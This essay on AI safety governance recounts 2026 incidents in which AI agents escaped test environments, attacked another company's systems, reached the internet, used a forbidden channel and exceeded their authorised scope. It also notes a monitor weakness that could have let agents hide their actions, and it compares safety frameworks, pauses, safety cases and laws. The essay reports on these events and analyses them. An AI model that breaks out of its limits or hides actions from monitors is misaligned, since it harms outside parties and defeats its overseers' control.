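The card showed that a model given an impossible hacking task might break into the systems around the test. It described one model acting alone, and nobody could have predicted from it that agents would organise themselves and attack another company. But by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had also seen the long-horizon model get past its restrictions, and researchers had known for at least a decade that AI systems trained with rewards find unintended ways to earn them.

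The company had already documented the main factors in the accident. In the hypothetical example of one hundred risks, most of the problems also arose after someone had documented the risk. No published account shows whether the people who designed the July test had read the o1 system card, or whether anyone had decided what to change in response to a finding like the one it contained.

### The pauses after the attack

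OpenAI first stopped the hacking test. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff found and shut down another copy from the same family on 29 July.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

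OpenAI also required its staff to use monitoring whenever they trained or tested its more capable models with tools. If an alert indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The people who want to continue must therefore prove that nothing is wrong, whereas on the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail.

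The problem came back anyway in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

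Outsiders have checked only part of this work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number comes from a review of past activity, so it does not measure how often agents still escape.

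After the July attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

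On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would begin pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

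Some news reports described the decision differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused general release. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can still build a model and use it internally, and OpenAI's trouble began with internal use. If Anthropic delays pre-training, the model does not exist for those extra weeks.

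### Astra and its successor

OpenAI slowed down partly because of the July attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

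OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the level. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security controls. Some work on Astra met the new standards and continued, but a significant number of tasks stayed on hold until staff could move them to safer systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The written threshold therefore seems to have affected what staff could do day to day, although the attack a few weeks earlier makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold alone.

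In September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and began releasing it. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This restriction was mitigation in the strict sense, since it aimed to make misuse less likely, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The company was also rewriting the framework it was applying, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

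Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time poor results in its own tests were apparently enough to stop a flagship product before any customer used it. Two serious incidents in the preceding months had probably made those results harder to dismiss.

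### Faults that developers did fix

Frontier safety frameworks have changed what some developers do, so the most common complaint about them, that they change nothing, is too strong. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had promised such protections for models above a certain capability level, and it switched them on in May 2025 although it was not sure that its models had reached that level. Some other companies then adopted similar filters. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

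In February 2026 Anthropic published a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes the company had run between April and September. Anthropic both chose the goal and graded the result, and finding weaknesses reduces the risk only if somebody then repairs them.

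AI systems may make some repairs much less work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks, had mitigated all ten targeted failures. The sample was small, and somebody had already identified each failure and decided that it deserved attention. OpenAI's staff had not made that decision in June, when they had an alert but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. A fix that works in a study also has to be added to the product before it protects anyone.

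### What the outside graders measure

SaferAI produces one of two independent ratings that try to compare developers. It examines how a company says it identifies, analyses, treats and governs its risks, and its highest score was Anthropic's 35%. The rating relies largely on published policies, so a company can earn credit for describing a good procedure, but the score shows less about whether staff follow it.

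The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to build ever more powerful AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered company documents, test results, survey answers and other evidence on 35 indicators. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies in six areas.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
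| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The panel gave its lowest marks for planning against existential risk, where no company scored above a D. The experts considered more than published policies, but they still depended on what companies disclosed. A grade such as C+ reflects their opinion of what a company ought to do, not an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm.

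OpenAI shared the index's top grade seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The index could still be useful, because the companies with lower grades might be running greater risks that nobody has noticed or reported. OpenAI also disclosed its incident in far more detail than the law required, and a company that had investigated less thoroughly would look safer. But evidence that an organisation has plans and policies is easier to collect than evidence of how its staff will respond to an alert like the one on Saturday 27 June. The Global Health Security Index had a similar weakness when it ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness.

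### What prompted each restraint

The companies gave different reasons for holding back in each case, and only some of those reasons involved a written policy.

| Restraint | What prompted it | Part played by a published policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filters, May 2025 | Inconclusive tests | The policy required the filters above a set level |
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behaviour after release | OpenAI mentions none |
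| Pause of the long-horizon model, 2026 | Behaviour in internal use | OpenAI mentions none |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | The July attack and the tests of Astra | The framework covered the test result |
| Extra controls on Astra, August 2026 | Tests | The framework set the Critical level |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September 2026 | Another escape | None reported |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests | None reported |
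| Anthropic's six-week delay, November 2026 | Higher standards, according to Amodei | Unclear |

Incidents and unexpected behaviour prompted OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and most of its pauses. Documents mattered most where a company had decided in advance which test result would require which safeguard, as with the weapons filters and Astra. The list probably understates the effect of policies, because safeguards that engineers add to meet internal rules seldom make the news, while a company's attack on another company is hard to conceal.

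The November delay is the hardest to classify. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy earlier that month. If so, the policy may have contributed to the delay, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

Competition explains some of these decisions better than others. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping the pause pledge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with his own list, including weapons filters that block a great deal, a delay to the model Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these came at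 substantial cost to Anthropic.

OpenAI paused for 11 days and Anthropic for six weeks, so competition did not make it impossible for a company to stop alone. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it and 11 days is about an eighth. Competition may therefore limit how long a company is willing to pause more than whether it pauses.

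A pause can also serve a company's interests. After the July attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents, so carrying on as before would also have been risky. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its share price rose by 8% around the time it announced its delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

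Competition is least convincing as an explanation for the missed warnings before the July attack. Nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests that anyone kept the hacking test running to beat a rival, and stopping one internal test in June would have disrupted the company far less than the pauses that followed. Its staff had the alert but did not connect it with what another team had seen a month earlier.

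## What makes a documented risk bind a decision

A law can require an organisation to study a danger without requiring it to act on the findings. In the United States, a dispute over a ski resort settled how much one of the best-known such laws requires.

In 1978 a developer applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The Forest Service wrote a statement of almost 150 pages, with 12 appendices, that covered five options, the largest with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. The agency was less worried about the ski slopes than about the houses and hotels that would follow, because their wood fires would pollute the valley and the buildings would take up land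 where mule deer spent the winter. It listed possible remedies, including limits on wood stoves and the purchase of land for migrating deer, but many of them depended on county and state officials.

An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to work out these remedies before granting a permit. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail but need not adopt any, because the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". As an example, the Court said the Forest Service could lawfully have permitted skiing even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd.

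The justices still thought the statement would influence the agency, because officials who have to describe a harm are less likely to overlook it, and publication warns other governments in time for them to act. But the justices contrasted the Act with laws that restrict the decision itself, such as the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. If the mule deer had been listed, a forecast of their disappearance could have stopped the permit.

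According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, an agency needs a complete mitigation plan if it relies on mitigation to justify its decision. Nobody built the resort, even though its opponents lost in the Supreme Court. A duty to document risks can give opponents information and time, but it leaves the outcome to whoever has the power to decide.

### Recommendations that somebody follows up

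Auditors and accident investigators usually can't order anyone to act, but they can keep a public list of their recommendations, ask for a reply to each, and record whether the reply was good enough.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks on its open recommendations to federal agencies at least once a year and posts their status online. It also writes to department heads about the most important ones, and sent 31 such letters in fiscal year 2025. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had implemented 77% of its past recommendations, against a target of 80%. The figure was 70% the year before, but GAO allowed agencies four years then and five years now. The two percentages therefore seem to describe the same batch of recommendations a year apart, so the increase probably shows that agencies keep working on old recommendations, not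 that they have become more willing to follow GAO's advice.

Some recommendations take more than five years to implement. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that help student borrowers, and the Department of Education introduced them in October 2024.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has a similar record. An old AVweb report, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, puts the Board's own success rate at almost 82% of more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code also requires the Board to send Congress a yearly list of recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation and the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with any explanation it received.

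British public inquiries have no comparable follow-up. A House of Lords committee complained in 2024 that governments have no obligation to act on an inquiry's report or to give reasons for rejecting its advice. The committee also pointed out, in comments carried by Local Government Lawyer, that an inquiry ceases to exist as soon as it reports, so it can't follow up on its own recommendations.

The UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) cites witnesses who said that the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, might never have happened if the authorities had made the changes recommended in 2013 after an inquest into an earlier fire at Lakanal House. The committee that heard the witnesses called it "inexcusable" not to implement a recommendation that the government had accepted.

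In 2014 an earlier Lords committee made 33 recommendations about how to run inquiries, and the government accepted 19. A decade later, only one could be identified as implemented, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* (2025).

| Source of the recommendations | Who follows up | Share implemented |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Its own staff, who report to Congress | 77% after five years |
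| NTSB | Its own staff, who report to Congress | Almost 82% in an older count |
| Lords committee of 2014 | Nobody, until another committee looked | 1 of the 19 accepted |

Tracking may not be the cause of this large difference. GAO works for Congress, which sets the budgets of the agencies GAO criticises, so those agencies have a reason to cooperate besides avoiding embarrassment. Staff at GAO and the NTSB also know people will judge them by their success rate, which could tempt them to recommend what agencies are likely to accept. The British figure covers a single set of recommendations. Some of the other 18 may have influenced practice without leaving a record, and a tracking system would have shown whether they did.

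The 2024 committee proposed a new parliamentary committee to do this work. 2 Hare Court (2025) reports that the government accepted six of the 2024 committee's nine recommendations. Ministers promised in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) to examine how to hold governments accountable for the recommendations they accept.

A high success rate can also hide the refusal that matters most. Aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. A related system, ADS-B In, lets pilots receive the broadcasts of other aircraft. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In 17 times since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates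 aviation, did not adopt the requirement.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, told senators that ADS-B In would have alerted the helicopter's pilots 48 seconds before the collision and the jet's pilots 59 seconds before it. The helicopter's pilots got no alert, and the jet's pilots got one 19.5 seconds before impact. Homendy chairs the NTSB, so she was defending its advice, but the agency had published that advice long before the accident.

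Homendy says pilots of even the oldest small aircraft could use the system with a tablet, a headset and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars. The Eno Center points out that requiring it everywhere raises practical and cost problems. A regulator can legitimately reject a safety measure as too expensive, and the law does not require the FAA to agree with the NTSB. If the FAA adopted 82 cheap recommendations out of 100 and rejected the one that would have saved the most lives, the NTSB's success rate would still be 82%.

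The Air Current reports that the FAA has since said it "will initiate rulemaking" on the equipment, but also that legislation in Congress could determine the timetable. By July 2026 the FAA and the Army had agreed to close a helicopter route near the airport, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026). Homendy complained that many serious gaps remained six months after the Board had issued 50 recommendations. She had reason to expect a long wait, because the Board first asked for collision avoidance systems in all civil aircraft after a crash in 1969, and it took two decades and an order from Congress before the FAA required one.

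### A limit agreed before anyone reaches it

People who receive a recommendation can still argue about what to do. Some software companies try to have that argument earlier by using an error budget. Managers and engineers decide how often a service may fail, and agree to stop adding features if it fails more often than that.

Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes a sample policy that sets a budget for failed requests. For a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and has a target of 99.9% success, the budget is 1,000 failures. If more than 1,000 requests fail, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident causes more than 200 failures, a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and make at least one repair a top priority.

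Agreeing on the rule in advance helps because neither side yet knows whom it will inconvenience. If a product manager later wants to launch on Friday, the engineers only have to show from the company's own records that the service has already failed too often, without having to prove that Friday's launch will cause an outage.

The sample policy also has an override. If people disagree about the calculation or the consequences, the chief technology officer decides. An override is sensible, since a company may need to make a change to comply with a new law. But if a leader grants every exception, the limit is no longer binding.

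Leaders can also weaken the rule without overriding it, by lowering the target. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the budget from 1,000 failures to 5,000, which puts the service that failed 1,100 times well within budget. NASA did something similar when it accepted more damage to *Challenger*'s seals. A NASA manager could also waive his own restriction before each flight, whereas an override of the budget rule comes from the chief technology officer, who is not the person who wants to launch.

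The evidence for error budgets comes mostly from engineers describing their own companies, so it is hard to say how many outages the budgets prevent. Error budgets also work best for failures that are frequent and usually do little harm, such as web service outages, because managers can count them and find out whether the limit is reasonable. Nuclear regulators can't set a limit by trial and error, because a single accident can do too much harm. Frontier AI developers have to rely on tests instead of counting accidents, and when a test result is ambiguous, they can argue about whether a model has crossed the limit.

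### Making the operator prove that it is safe

A safety case constrains an operator more than a limit does, because the operator may not proceed until someone else accepts the case's argument that the system is safe enough.

Britain adopted this approach offshore after the deadliest accident in offshore oil history. On 6 July 1988 gas leaked on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, and the explosions and fire destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. The leak began after the night shift started a pump whose safety valve maintenance workers had removed that day. A permit recorded the work, but it was in the wrong place and the night shift had not seen it.

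Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted all of them. Operators had to write a safety case for each installation, identifying the major hazards and showing how they controlled them. From 1993, the Health and Safety Executive had to accept the safety case before a new installation could operate. Cullen had also wanted safety regulation to move to the Executive from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

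No British platform has had a fire or explosion on that scale since. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters are rare. If the old rules would have led to one every 20 years on average, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026. Companies also improved their equipment in those years and had the earlier disaster as a warning. Platforms with accepted safety cases can also still be in poor repair. When the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it often found equipment in poor condition.

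The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft shows how badly a safety case can go wrong. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The design had put fuel close to a source of ignition for decades, and the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case should have noticed this.

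*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that preparing the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the flaw and prevent the accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of this work between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

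The two cases differ in the consequences of a poor argument. An oil company that fails to persuade the regulator cannot start production. The Nimrod was already in service, and the Ministry of Defence needed it in Afghanistan. The ministry was also in effect accepting a case about its own aircraft, and everyone had started with the conclusion and needed only a document to support it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion that the equipment is safe. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he thought the people who operate the equipment should write them, since they have to use them. His review led to a new Military Aviation Authority in 2010, with more independence from those who buy and fly the aircraft.

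### What the AI laws demand

The same distinctions help sort the rules for frontier AI that governments had adopted by late 2026. A rule can require a document, a check by an outsider, or an action that makes the system safer, and it may or may not be enforceable.

| Measure | Document | Outside check | Action | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Safety framework and a report on each model | External evaluators, with exceptions | Reduce serious risks; under the Code, proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable | European Commission |
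| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports and incident reports | None | Follow the company's own framework | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | None | Much the same as California | State attorney general |
| White House accord | Internal controls | External auditor | None that is legally binding | Nobody |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to public health, safety or society. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives one way to comply. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to every such developer that sells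 in the EU.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. By the end of the year it had held these powers for only a few months, so there is little record to judge them by. Developers also still choose the level of risk they call acceptable. The Commission can challenge that choice, but its staff would need to understand the tests nearly as well as the people who ran them.

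California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also follow the framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore makes a company's voluntary commitments legally binding, although the company still decides what to commit to.

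This gives developers a reason to promise less. A vague commitment such as "we will consider appropriate measures" is much harder to violate than a specific one such as "we will stop training if the model passes this test." Documents that become evidence in court raise the same problem, because a precise sentence can be used against the company that wrote it. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, since it published its reasons when it did so.

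New York's legislators first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like the Endangered Species Act, it would have limited the decision itself. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Developers must still report incidents sooner than in California, within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but a faster report doesn't make a model safer unless somebody acts on it.

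Illinois' SB 315 appears to go further than either state by adding independent audits. Whether the audits reduce any risk would depend on who selects the auditor and what happens after a bad result. New York City's law on hiring software lets the employer decide both.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and agreed to internal controls and a board committee as well. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored an auditor's findings would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure might be a serious threat to a company that wants government contracts, but a president can withdraw the threat at any time.

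### Checks before and during training

Most of these rules take effect when a company releases a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was anything to release, so a law that applied only to products could have worked as intended without preventing the attack.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. Before starting a run, a developer would have to argue that its monitoring and barriers were good enough. Requiring this before training makes sense because a model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous before any customer uses it. If the hacking test had had a safety case, OpenAI's staff would have needed a reason to continue after the June alert, and the agents' use of a forbidden message board would have contradicted the argument that the barriers worked.

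But a safety case for training could turn out like those written after Piper Alpha or like the Nimrod's. If OpenAI both writes the case and accepts it, a team that has already reserved the computers for a large run has a strong incentive to find its own argument persuasive. Kroll and colleagues describe much of the auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and a long safety case that nobody outside OpenAI can reject would fit that description. Engineers also understand the ways an AI system can fail less well than they understand gas leaks. An honest case might often have to conclude that nobody knows whether the run is safe, and it would then matter a great deal whether that conclusion stopped the run or let it proceed.

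Outsiders could make such a case harder to fake. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside an AI company and don't have to rely on what it publishes. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the message board in May and the alert in June, and realised they were connected.

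An evaluator who sees a problem still needs a way to make the company respond. QinetiQ had access to the Nimrod's safety case and endorsed it despite its flaws. A company can ask the evaluators it invited to leave, unless a law or contract prevents it, and evaluators who depend on the invitation may soften their criticism. The pledges would be worth more if evaluators could report directly to a government agency with the power to stop a training run.

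Even without that power, evaluators could copy the NTSB by publishing each recommendation with the company's reply and listing it as open until they had checked the repair themselves. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's systems after the July attack would then still have been listed as open when OpenAI resumed training, because the evaluators had not verified the patches.
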